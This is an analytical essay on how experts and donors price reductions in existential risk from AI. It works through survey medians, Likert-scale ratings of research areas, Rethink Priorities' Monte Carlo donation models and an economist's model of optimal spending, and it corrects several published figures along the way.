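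Alexander's survey asked respondents to suppose that the likely range of US AI policies, centred on the 50th-percentile outcome by their own standards, would shift to centre on the 55th, with the same variance. The size of this improvement is unclear because it depends on how far apart the respondent thinks good and bad policies are. If a respondent believes existential risk could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending on US policy, with every value equally likely, the shift lowers expected risk from 15% to 14%, or 100 basis points. If the range is 14% to 16%, the reduction is 10 basis points. A critic who had complained that 5% was badly defined said, after reading the definition, that they saw little difference between the 50th and 55th percentiles and would probably choose the video explainers.

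The objection looks strong when the values are converted to prices per basis point. At $8.1 million, the first person would be valuing a basis point at $81,000 and the second at $810,000, while the lowest answer to Zhang's question was $25 million. For $8.1 million to be consistent with a price of $100 million per basis point, the gap between the worst and best US policies would have to be about 1.6 basis points of risk. Hardly anyone who works on AI policy can believe the gap is that small. The respondents might have thought that a good grantmaker reduces risk at extremely low cost, or they might not have been thinking about risk at all. It's also possible that none of them believed the improvement was worth $8.1 million.

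### A median that nobody holds

The $8.1 million is the product of two medians, 65 researchers for the policy improvement and $125,000 for a researcher. Multiplying medians like this can give a figure far from anyone's opinion. Here are three invented respondents whose answers have the same two medians:

| Respondent | Policy improvement, in researchers | One researcher | Policy improvement, in dollars |
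|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | $1 million | $65 million |
| B | 1,000 | $125,000 | $125 million |
| C | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Median | 65 | $125,000 | $65 million |

If these three were asked directly what the improvement was worth in dollars, their median answer would be $65 million, eight times the $8.1 million. The error can also be an overestimate. If A valued a researcher at $10,000, B valued the improvement at 5 researchers, and C valued the improvement at 1,000 researchers and a researcher at $1 million, the two medians would be unchanged but the direct median would be $650,000.

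The trouble arises because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other. It affects every ratio that commenters derived from the results, including 93 typical policy people equalling 5 points of US policy and mass protests improving policy by 0.06%. The commenter who listed these thought a couple of them sounded "super wrong". The comparison between US policy and a big company's approach to safety is also flawed because Alexander added the company question partway through, so its median comes from a smaller group of people.

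Because Alexander published the anonymised answers, an analyst can easily fix this by multiplying each person's two answers and then taking the median of the products. Geometric means also avoid the problem, because the geometric mean of the products always equals the product of the geometric means (about $16 million for A, B and C). But extreme answers affect a geometric mean much more than a median, and a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

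The individual answers still have some meaning. A commenter who analysed the data found that people who valued policy work highly also tended to value think tanks highly, and that outreach and technical work formed similar clusters. This suggests that respondents had real opinions about kinds of work, though not, as the commenter added, that those opinions were right.

### Rating 105 research areas

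Rating scales are easier to answer than exchange rates because people only have to say how far they agree with a statement, rather than come up with numbers. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and its collaborators, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and used a rating scale to rank them. The researchers invited 515 specialists, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025.

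Respondents chose the broad categories they knew about and then considered two statements for each area within them:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

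O'Brien and colleagues scored answers from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). For each area, they multiplied the average importance score by the average tractability score to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
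| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Controlling access to models and hardening interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
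| Analysing how training settles on a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The first six rows show the six highest-ranked areas, the seventh shows the area ranked 44th, and the last shows the lowest-ranked of the 76 areas that received a score. The other 29 areas had too few ratings to be scored, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research.

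The 53 people gave 546 assessments, or about five per area, so one person's answers could change the order at the top of the table. Three people rated the importance of the first area, and all three strongly agreed. If a fourth had answered "neutral", its importance would have dropped to 4.5 and its promise to 19.13, level with testing for hacking ability. The sixth area deserves more of a donor's attention than its rank suggests, because 16 people rated it and they mostly agreed.

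O'Brien and colleagues also published a list of the 15 most promising areas. The list appears to be the top 15 by promise, although they described it as the areas averaging at least 4 on both questions. The areas in 11th and 12th place averaged 3.86 and 3.5 on tractability, and pluralistic value alignment, which averaged exactly 4 on both questions, came 19th and isn't on the list.

Comparisons between areas are even less reliable because different people rated different areas. O'Brien and colleagues first invited researchers whose papers they had picked as examples of work in each area, and they encouraged respondents to rate the areas they knew best, so many may have been rating their own field. If specialists in one field are more enthusiastic than specialists in another, the first field ranks higher even if money would do no more good there. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and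 colleagues couldn't check for this. This selection also makes it less impressive that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

The wording may also have favoured some kinds of work. The tractability statement referred to "measurable" progress, which is easier to promise for research that consists of measuring, and nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. The two-year limit works against research that takes longer to produce results.

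### Why a 4 is not twice a 2

On this scale 2 means "disagree" and 4 means "agree". The numbers put the answers in order, but nothing makes agreement twice as much of anything as disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues could just as well have scored the answers from 0 to 4, and the ratios between areas would have been quite different:

| Scoring | Predicting emerging abilities | Analysing how training settles | Ratio |
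|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, as published | 5 × 4.25 = 21.25 | 2 × 2.33 = 4.67 | 4.6 |
| 0 to 4 | 4 × 3.25 = 13 | 1 × 1.33 = 1.33 | 9.75 |

Both rows use the same answers, but changing where the scale starts can change even the order. Access control ranks above research on tamper-proof hardware on the published scale, by 13.06 to 12.76, but just below it when the scale starts from zero.

The scale also limits how different two areas can look. The highest possible promise score is 25 times the lowest, whereas the estimates of risk averted in earlier sections differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. If each step up the scale stood for ten times as much benefit, an area that three people rated 1, 3 and 5 would have about 34 times the average benefit of one rated 3, 3 and 3, even though their average scores would be the same. This matters most where raters disagree. Twelve people rated the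 building of AI systems whose safety can be formally verified, and they disagreed more than the raters of any other area. Its averages of 3.92 and 3.33 give the false impression that they agreed on moderate ratings.

Agreement ratings don't measure how much risk would be reduced. Suppose solving problem A would certainly remove a tenth of the risk, while solving problem B would have a one in four chance of removing all of it and would otherwise do nothing. A careful respondent could strongly agree that solving A would significantly reduce the risk, and disagree that solving B would. A would then score 5 and B would score 2, although solving B would remove 2.5 times as much risk in expectation.

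The two statements also can't be combined into a cost-effectiveness estimate. One is about solving a whole area and the other is about making progress with $10 million, so a donor doesn't know how much of the area $10 million would solve. "Severe harm" starts at 100 deaths, so an area that prevents industrial accidents can score as highly as one that prevents extinction. The lowest score is 1, so respondents couldn't use the scale to record that an area does harm. One respondent worried that research on predicting emerging abilities, which ranked first, might help developers build more capable systems and cancel out its own benefits, but could only record this in a comment box.

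A funder can still use the ratings to shorten a list of 105 areas before studying any of them closely, because an area that beats another on both averages stays ahead whether the scale starts at 0, 1 or 10. The funder can also see from the disagreements where one more expert's opinion won't settle much. Keeping importance and tractability separate is more informative than multiplying them. Access control averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, which a funder with $200 million might take as a reason to study it more closely. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, longer programmes for areas like this. That is a reasonable guess, but they asked only about $10 million, and an area that $10 million can't advance may not advance with $100 million either.

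Some surveys ask explicitly about cost-effectiveness. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists to rank projects for protecting AI systems, separately by importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy for deterring attacks on AI ranked first for importance, while a free online hub of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. A small, cheap project can easily have the best ratio of benefit to cost, but once it is funded, further money would go to other projects, and a ranking doesn't show how much less cost-effective those are.

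Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular, a company that employs three of the authors, sells red-teaming and helped design the interviews and workshop. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research organisation where several other authors work, had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured the companies involved.

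*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts about how severe various AI risks are, who is vulnerable and who should be responsible, but not about how well anyone could reduce the risks. It warns that its priorities reflect perceived danger and not a cost-benefit analysis, and proposes a separate study of how effective and tractable the remedies are. A donor who chose what to fund using only the severity ratings would be ignoring tractability.

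### More or less

Funders usually have to decide whether to move money at the margin, rather than whether to fund an area at all. A survey in February 2026 asked about such marginal decisions. Its respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) covers the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The survey also asked how likely a catastrophe was.

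For each area, respondents said whether "on the current margin" the community working on existential risk should direct more or less resources to it, from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2):

| Area | Average score |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| "Better futures", or making the long-run future go well beyond mere survival | +0.51 |
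| Misaligned AI taking over | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 wanted more or much more for the first. O'Brien and colleagues had listed methods for limiting concentrations of power as a research area, but too few people rated it to give it a score.

The average result for misaligned AI is surprising from people who lead AI safety organisations, but respondents were divided. Those who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the problem, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards spending less.

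A commenter thought the wording explained some of the surprise. Some people probably assumed that total resources could grow and asked for more of nearly everything. Others probably assumed a fixed total, so they had to ask for less in one area to get more in another. Suppose five people assume growth and mark both AI takeover and human takeover +1, while five assume a fixed total and mark AI takeover −1 and human takeover +1. AI takeover then averages 0 and human takeover +1, even though nobody thinks AI takeover should get exactly its present share. An elicitor could prevent this by giving each person a fixed sum to divide, or by stating how much the total will grow.

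Respondents to the survey also picked up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth of 14, chosen by 15% of the 58 who answered. One respondent noted that the answer depended heavily on who was giving the money and how. Attendees who wrote memos for the event broadly agreed that a shortage of talented people, not of funding, was holding the field back. If so, an extra dollar may achieve little in an area that everyone wants to grow, unless it also brings in people.

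Critics doubted that the attendees represented the field. One guessed that the organisers had invited a circle that accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The same critic pointed out that the organisers' reading list included several widely read memos arguing for more attention to human takeover. The organiser accepted that this could have had some effect, but said that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

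The leaders' preference for policy over technical work seems to conflict with Alexander's results, in which a typical policy person was worth only 0.7 of a technical researcher. The two surveys had different respondents and were 18 months apart, but one person could also hold both views, because the exchange rate leaves out cost. If a policy person costs half as much to train and employ as a researcher, they provide 40% more value per dollar. The leaders' answers also depend on how much funding they thought each area was already getting, and funding changes quickly. By Manifund's count, funding for AI safety was on course to roughly triple between 2025 and 2026, so an area that needed more in February could have had plenty by December.

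## A model that lets donors enter their own distributions

Survey averages are of little use to a donor who disagrees with the respondents. In November 2023, Rethink Priorities released the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which let donors enter their own beliefs (Rethink Priorities, 2023). It compared projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Donors entered a range for each input instead of a single number, and the model gave results in DALYs averted per $1,000, where a DALY is one lost year of healthy life.

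### From entries to a result

For an AI safety project, the main entries were:

- what the project costs
- the chance that it has any effect
- the chance that the effect, if there is one, is good
- how much risk a successful project removes
- the yearly risk of extinction in each future era
- how many years ahead to count, and how fast people might spread to other stars

The tool combined these by Monte Carlo sampling. It drew one value at random from each range, then randomly determined whether the project had an effect, whether the effect was good and whether a catastrophe happened. If the project prevented extinction, the sample counted all the years of life that followed, up to a default cut-off 1,000 years ahead. If the project caused extinction, the sample counted those years as a loss. Otherwise it counted zero. The tool did this 150,000 times and averaged the results.

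Rethink Priorities simulated the failures so that donors could see how often their money would achieve nothing, which matters to anyone who dislikes long shots. Multiplying everything by the chance of success would have been simpler, but it would not have shown donors this.

A commenter asked why the tool needed simulation. It often doesn't if the donor only wants the average. When the result is a product of independent inputs, its average equals the product of their averages, so the donor can just multiply those. Ranges can still change the answer, because people asked for a single number tend to give a typical value, which is lower than the average when the range has a long tail of high values. Dividing by an uncertain quantity also causes problems, as NunoSempere's $94 billion mean showed. Rethink Priorities planned to stop showing cost per DALY for this reason, since the figure is infinite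 in any sample where the spending has no effect.

The tool also drew every input independently, so it couldn't represent inputs that may be related. Suppose the future is equally likely to be small, worth 1 unit, or vast, worth 1,000, and a project that makes a difference has a 70% chance of saving it and a 30% chance of destroying it. If those chances are the same in both futures, the project is worth about +200 units on average. If the chance of saving it is instead 95% in the small future and 45% in the vast one, the average chance is still 70%, but the project is worth about −50 units. Rethink Priorities warned that this kind of link, between backfiring and fast space settlement, could make safety work look massively harmful.

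### A small AI project

The tool came with sample projects. The reported defaults for its small AI misalignment project were a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there was an effect, a 70% chance that it was good. A successful project removed between 1 and 55 microdooms. If that is a 90% interval on a lognormal distribution, the typical value is 7 microdooms and the average is 16. With harms as large as benefits, the expected reduction is

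0.036 × (0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 16) ≈ 0.23 microdooms

At $100 million per basis point, that is worth about $230,000. The next table shows how many microdooms are averted for different chances that an effect is good and different sizes of the harm if it is bad.

| Average harm if the project backfires | 50% good | 70% good | 90% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 microdooms | +0.14 | +0.32 | +0.49 |
| 16 | 0 | +0.23 | +0.46 |
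| 32 | −0.29 | +0.06 | +0.40 |
| 48 | −0.58 | −0.12 | +0.35 |

At 70%, the project does net harm if the average harm is more than 2.33 times the average benefit (0.7 ÷ 0.3). At 90%, the threshold is nine times. The 96.4% makes every figure in the table smaller but can't change its sign, so a donor who disputes it would change the cost-effectiveness estimate but not the decision whether to fund the project at all.

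Donors could change the 70%, but they couldn't set the size of the harm separately. Rethink Priorities agreed that a separate setting would be more realistic but left it out to keep the tool simple. Because harms and benefits were drawn from the same range, only a donor who thought backfiring more likely than success would get a negative expected value.

### Why the average kept changing sign

Yet when users counted a long future, the same entries could produce a positive average in one run and a negative average in the next. This was a sampling problem. The small project has an effect in 3.6% of samples, and in those it has, on average, a 16-in-a-million chance of deciding whether humanity survives. A run of 150,000 samples should therefore contain 0.09 cases in which the project is decisive, or about one in every dozen runs.

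Bigger projects produce more of these cases, but the cases vary enormously in value. People spreading from Earth at a steady speed fill a volume that grows with the cube of time, so one sample with fast expansion can outweigh all the others. If the work backfires in that sample, the average is negative. Derek Shiller, who wrote the tool's introduction, said that if the work backfires in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of runs might have a negative average. The average stabilized only after billions of samples.

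A commenter suggested calculating the chance of averting extinction exactly and simulating only the value of survival. For the small project, this means multiplying 0.23 microdooms by the average value of the future, so the sign of the result never changes. Michael Dickens, who had helped build the tool, later wrote code for exact methods of this kind in his spare time, but hadn't tried running the tool on it.

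### Could safety work do net harm?

People disagree about the 70% figure, and drawing more samples cannot settle the disagreement. One reason to set it lower is NunoSempere's worry that warnings about AI attract reckless developers. Another is that safety research makes AI systems more useful and so more likely to be released.

Suppose a company will release a powerful system only if it estimates the chance of catastrophe at below 10%. Without safety research the chance is 20%, and the company doesn't release the system. Research lowers the chance to 8%, and the company releases it. The research has made the system safer, but the world now faces an 8% risk instead of none. The company's limit is too high for everyone else because most of the loss would fall on other people, including those not yet born.

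The company might have released the system even without the research. If q is the probability that it would have held back, the expected risk without the research is 20% × (1 − q), which is less than 8% only if q is above 60%. This calculation understates the risk without the research, because a company that holds back this year may release the system next year.

The value of safety research also depends heavily on how AI systems fail. If they gradually become more dangerous, each bit of research removes some harm, and early accidents serve as warnings to everyone. If they seem safe until a sudden jump in ability, research that fixes the visible faults could give developers false confidence. Theoretical work with no use in today's products is less likely to speed up a release, though it may prove irrelevant.

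Some people argue for continuing anyway because a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A commenter thought the opposite was often true, since people who are paid to do something are hard to stop. NunoSempere gives interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, as an example of low-risk research, but concedes that choosing such topics doesn't prevent the field from drawing attention to AI. A donor could therefore reasonably enter 90% for one project and 55% for another.

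### Checking a published price

The tool's largest sample AI project was a "megaproject" costing $8 billion to $20 billion. NunoSempere reports that its defaults involve a 0.6% reduction in existential risk, "or 1 basis point for $1.6M to $4M". These figures can't both be right, because a reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, which would cost $133 million to $333 million each. At his prices, the project would have to remove 50 percentage points of risk.

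The 0.6% is also doubtful, because it comes from a forum comment on the tool and doesn't fit the default entries that other users recorded. Those defaults are a 2.7% chance of any effect, a 70% chance that the effect is good, and a reduction of 0.1 to 5 percentage points if the project succeeds. The typical value in that range is 0.7 points, so the 0.6 looks like the reduction from a project that has already succeeded. The average of the range is about 1.4 points. Multiplying that average by the 1.9% chance of success (2.7% × 70%) gives 0.027 points, or 2.7 basis points, at $3.0 billion to $7.4 billion per basis point.

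The tool's output provides a check. One user recorded 154 DALYs per $1,000 for the megaproject. If 8 billion people live on Earth for 1,000 years, a basis point is worth 800 million years of life, which gives the last column below:

| How the risk reduction is read | Price per basis point | Implied DALYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percentage points, as the review's price requires | $1.6 million to $4 million | 200,000 to 500,000 |
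| 0.6 points | $133 million to $333 million | 2,400 to 6,000 |
| 0.027 points, after allowing for failure | $3.0 billion to $7.4 billion | 110 to 270 |

Only the bottom row fits 154. The match is rough because the output also subtracts backfires and includes catastrophes that kill fewer people, but the other rows are too high by factors of at least 15 and 1,000. The published 0.6% therefore converts to $133 million to $333 million per basis point if success is certain. For a donor deciding whether to fund the megaproject, the chance of failure raises the expected cost to billions of dollars per basis point.

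These results don't show what AI safety work costs. Shiller's team had planned to provide authoritative defaults but couldn't agree on them, and told users to put very little trust in the defaults it supplied. One user found it hard to believe that $8 billion would buy such a small chance of success. Shiller replied that the technical problem might be too hard for money to solve, or easy enough to solve without it, and that getting companies and governments to adopt a solution would be daunting.

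### Bed nets and risk aversion

A companion study from the same team estimated how cost-effective a project to reduce AI or other existential risks must be to beat malaria nets if donors care only about the next few generations. It covered benefits over the next 120 to 180 years and compared twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. Malaria nets averted 19 DALYs per $1,000. To do ten times as well, a project needed to reduce existential risk by about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars.

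The threshold depends on the time period donors count. Removing 1.5 basis points of risk for 8 billion people over 150 years saves 180 million years of life, or 180 years per $1,000 if the project costs $1 billion. If donors count only people alive today, with 40 years left each, the project has to remove about 6 basis points per billion dollars to save as many.

This comparison is for donors who are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. The study also tried several kinds of risk aversion. One kind describes donors who especially dislike the thought of their own money doing nothing or doing harm:

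| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points per $1 billion | DALYs per $1,000, risk-neutral | With slight aversion to doing no good or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 | Worse than nothing |
| Likely to matter, could backfire | 90% | 55% | 1.5 | 200 | Worse than nothing |
| Likely to matter, probably good | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 | Still worth funding |
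| Long shot | 20% | 55% | 6.9 | 806 | Worse than nothing |

The long shot is 42 times as good as bed nets on average, but a slightly risk-averse donor would rather not fund it. The same donor would still fund the project that is probably good, although its average is only a quarter of the long shot's. Evidence that a project won't backfire is more useful to such a donor than evidence that it might achieve a great deal.

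Other donors dislike raising the probability of a catastrophe but give a project credit for lowering it, even if no catastrophe would have happened anyway. They still place a high value on projects with a 90% chance of an effect and a 90% chance that the effect is good. Others are averse to terrible outcomes for the world, whoever causes them. This makes existential risk projects look better relative to bed nets, because extinction is among the worst outcomes. Risk aversion can therefore count for or against AI safety, depending on which kind a donor has.

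The study favored existential risk projects by assuming that a backfire would do only a fraction as much harm as a success would do good. This assumption guaranteed that every project had a positive average effect.

### The 2026 successor

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among other funds, and the Donor Compass, a quiz that suggests a personal split (Rethink Priorities, 2026). Both use a new model, in which the AI option is Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. The quiz has four main questions, and an advanced mode lets donors set how much they value different benefits, how much weight to give each of six future periods, and how to treat risk.

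Donors no longer enter the chance that AI work succeeds or backfires. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the cost-effectiveness estimates for each fund are fixed, and most inputs are still single numbers, with more distributions planned. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* says donors can apply a multiplier to each fund to allow for the effects of advanced AI, which can raise or lower the size of a fund's score but can't turn a good fund into a harmful one. Donors who want to work with the assumptions behind an AI estimate need another model, such as the one from Dickens's *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (2026), which is available on SquiggleHub, a site for sharing such calculations.

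Attitudes to risk matter even more in the new model. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* scores the funds for a donor who values only humans but counts the far future. It then scores them again for a donor who distrusts the most optimistic outcomes:

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score with the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
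| Frontier AI Fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The second column gives full weight to the lower 97.5% of outcomes, including the worst, and rapidly less weight to better ones. Almost all the value of a catastrophic risk fund comes from rare successes, so discounting them while fully counting the rare backfires makes its score negative.

The two scores for the AI fund also show that its estimated gains and losses are nearly equal. Discounting removes gains and leaves the losses, so the losses must be roughly 2.7 × 10³¹ or more. The gains exceed them by only 1.1 × 10³⁰, or about 4%. If the estimated harm were 5% larger, the fund would score as harmful even for a risk-neutral donor, and nobody knows the harm from AI safety grants that precisely. By the same reasoning, Sentinel Bio's gains could be 20 times its losses.

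When donors are unsure which attitude to take, such enormous scores also make the allocation depend heavily on how the attitudes are combined. Suppose a donor with $10 million gives 80% weight to scepticism about the best outcomes and 20% to risk neutrality. If the money is divided by those weights, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far larger than 20,000. The Cross-Cause Fund mixes several methods, so its split depends partly on a choice about how to combine opinions.

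Some of the new inputs came from very informal elicitation. At launch, the model cut the value of all non-AI funds by 40% to allow for AI disrupting their work. A staff member explained that he chose 40% by combining his own judgement with the views of several people he had asked, including some at AI companies. He hoped to replace this with a formal survey or a Delphi panel. Rethink Priorities found that raising the cut to 90% didn't send much more money to AI, because donors' attitudes to risk still limited AI's share. The fund is already using the model to allocate money, though not yet much. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports a first round of just over $700,000.

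### Resilient foods against AI safety

Researchers have also used Monte Carlo models to compare AI safety with other ways of protecting the future. In a peer-reviewed 2022 paper, David Denkenberger and his co-authors compared AI safety with resilient foods, which people could produce with little or no sunlight. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a disaster such as a nuclear winter.

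Some of the inputs came from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes in one version, and from one of the co-authors in the other. The AI side drew on earlier modelling by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group that compared donation options, and by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. The authors were about 99% confident that the next dollar for resilient foods would do more good than the three-billionth dollar for AI safety. For the hundred-millionth dollar spent on foods, their confidence was 86% with the survey inputs and 95% with the co-author's.

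Even with 86% confidence that foods are more cost-effective, AI safety could still achieve more per dollar on average. Suppose foods always achieve 10 units per dollar, while AI safety achieves 1 unit in 86% of samples and 100 in the other 14%. AI safety then averages about 15 units per dollar. The percentages also reflect only uncertainty about the inputs. Denkenberger and his co-authors acknowledged that doubts about the models themselves considerably reduced their overall confidence.

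The AI estimate had a median of $2.5 million per microdoom, or $250 million per basis point. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities later roughly estimated that a pilot project to scale up food production in a nuclear winter would cost about $260 million per basis point, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. By these figures, the two causes are about equally cost-effective. ALLFED objects that Buhl's project would cost $10 million to $100 million, and says it now plans much cheaper pilots with a similar effect.

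AI safety spending has also grown faster than the paper predicted. At the $1.85 billion that Manifund's digest projects for 2026, total spending will soon pass $3 billion. If returns are logarithmic, the price of a basis point doubles when total spending doubles, so the six-billionth dollar would buy risk reduction at $500 million per basis point. On the other side, ALLFED has pointed out that if powerful AI arrives soon and either ends civilisation or makes it much safer, there are fewer years left in which a nuclear winter could matter. But it also thinks that the yearly risk of nuclear war has risen since the war in Ukraine began, and that the comparison hasn't changed much.

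## An economist's model of what society should spend

The comparisons so far started from a donor choosing where to give a fixed sum. Economists usually ask how much of its income a whole society should spend on reducing a danger. Jones (2025) asks this about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, using American figures.

Jones, a Stanford economist, starts with the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when writing safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person (1% × $10 million), which is more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger arrives within two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid-19 in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he concedes there is little reason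 to think 4% was the best amount.

### Where the $10 million comes from

Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates how much people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, and says it does not price individual lives. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

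Researchers infer these amounts from the extra pay that workers get in dangerous jobs, or ask people directly in surveys. *Revisiting EPA's VSL* (Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick, 2023) traces the agency's figure to 17 wage studies and five surveys conducted between 1974 and 1991. The agency fitted a distribution to 26 estimates from this literature and took the mean, which EPA (2016) puts at $9.7 million for 2013. The Department of Transportation used $9.2 million for the same year and now uses $14.2 million. Its current figure would raise Jones's $100,000 to $142,000.

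So even the best-supported input in the model is partly elicited. According to EPA (2024), the ideal value would come from the people affected and match the type of risk, but analysts rarely have the time or money to get one. No wage study covers extinction. Scaling up from small risks is also questionable, because a 1% risk is far larger than the risks most workers are paid to take, and nobody can pay more than a year's income in a year.

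### The model

Jones imagines one selfish person who stands for everybody and divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. Extinction either happens at the end of a period of T years or doesn't happen at all. The person chooses the spending that maximises

utility of consumption now + (1 − δ) × β × V

where δ is the probability of extinction, V is the value of life after the period, and β discounts the future by 1% a year. Spending lowers δ but leaves less to consume. The best amount is reached when the utility lost by giving up another dollar equals the expected value of the life it protects. Each further sacrifice hurts more, because in this model a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

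The model also needs a mitigation function, which links spending to the risk that remains. Jones uses an exponential curve that simplifies to

δ = (1 − φ) × R + φ × R × (1 − ξ)ⁿ

R is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and n is total spending measured in years of GDP. Spending one year of GDP eliminates a share ξ of the removable risk that is left.

| Input | Baseline | Range simulated | Source |
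|---|---|---|---|
| R, risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% | Chosen to be cautious; AI researchers' median answer in a survey was 5% or 10% |
| φ, share money could remove | 50% | 0–100% | Assumed |
| ξ, share of that removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% | Assumed |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 | $10 million ÷ $56,000 |
| T, years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 | Jones's judgement of AI progress |

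With these baseline values, Jones finds that optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5%, 23.2% if it is 2%, and 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Valuing one future generation as large as the present population raises optimal spending to 29.5%.

He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input evenly from its range:

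| Simulation | Average best share of GDP | Runs with at least 1% | Runs with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, risk up to 2% | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Values one future generation | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Selfish, risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

The best spending is zero when even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones's approximate test is whether ξ × T × W is below 1, where W is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove all the removable risk. At the baseline, W is 0.6 and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, ξ would be 0.1, the product would be 0.6, and society should spend nothing.

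### A problem with the baseline

In slides from August 2025, Jones summarises the baseline by saying that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. The full programme spends 15.8% of GDP for ten years, which costs about $134,000 per person. It reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person, so a selfish society should refuse to spend either amount.

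The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones's equation expresses spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption. After discounting and allowing for the ten years that have passed, a remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, or 12 ten-year periods. Using 12 removes T from his test, so the product falls from 3 to 0.3 and the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero.

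Higher risks can still justify large budgets. With the units corrected, spending in the baseline case is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. The published answer of 8.3% of GDP then corresponds to a risk of 5% instead of 0.5%, and the answer of 15.8% corresponds to a risk of 10% instead of 1%. Risks of 5% and 10% are both in line with the survey of AI researchers. But under the corrected test, Jones's main simulation gives zero spending in roughly 85% of cases, instead of 33%. If the risk can be as high as 10%, about half of cases give zero spending.

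These figures come from Jones's March 2025 draft. In the abstract of the chapter he later published, he still says that spending at least 1% of GDP can be justified in most of the scenarios.

### How effective is mitigation?

The result depends on φ and ξ whatever the units, and Jones cites no evidence for either. In his slides, he gives the $100,000 calculation, then calls it incomplete without an estimate of how effective mitigation is. Since he has no such estimate, he lets both inputs vary across nearly their whole possible range.

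Jones's simulated ranges exclude every price per basis point given by the forum respondents who were thinking about what funders could buy, even though the ranges look wide enough to include any reasonable opinion. US GDP is about $29 trillion. At the baseline, the first dollars reduce risk at a rate of about 35 basis points per year of GDP, or $830 billion per basis point. The cheapest combination in the simulated ranges, with a 2% risk that is entirely removable, costs about $31 billion for the first basis point. Those respondents gave prices between $25 million and $1 billion.

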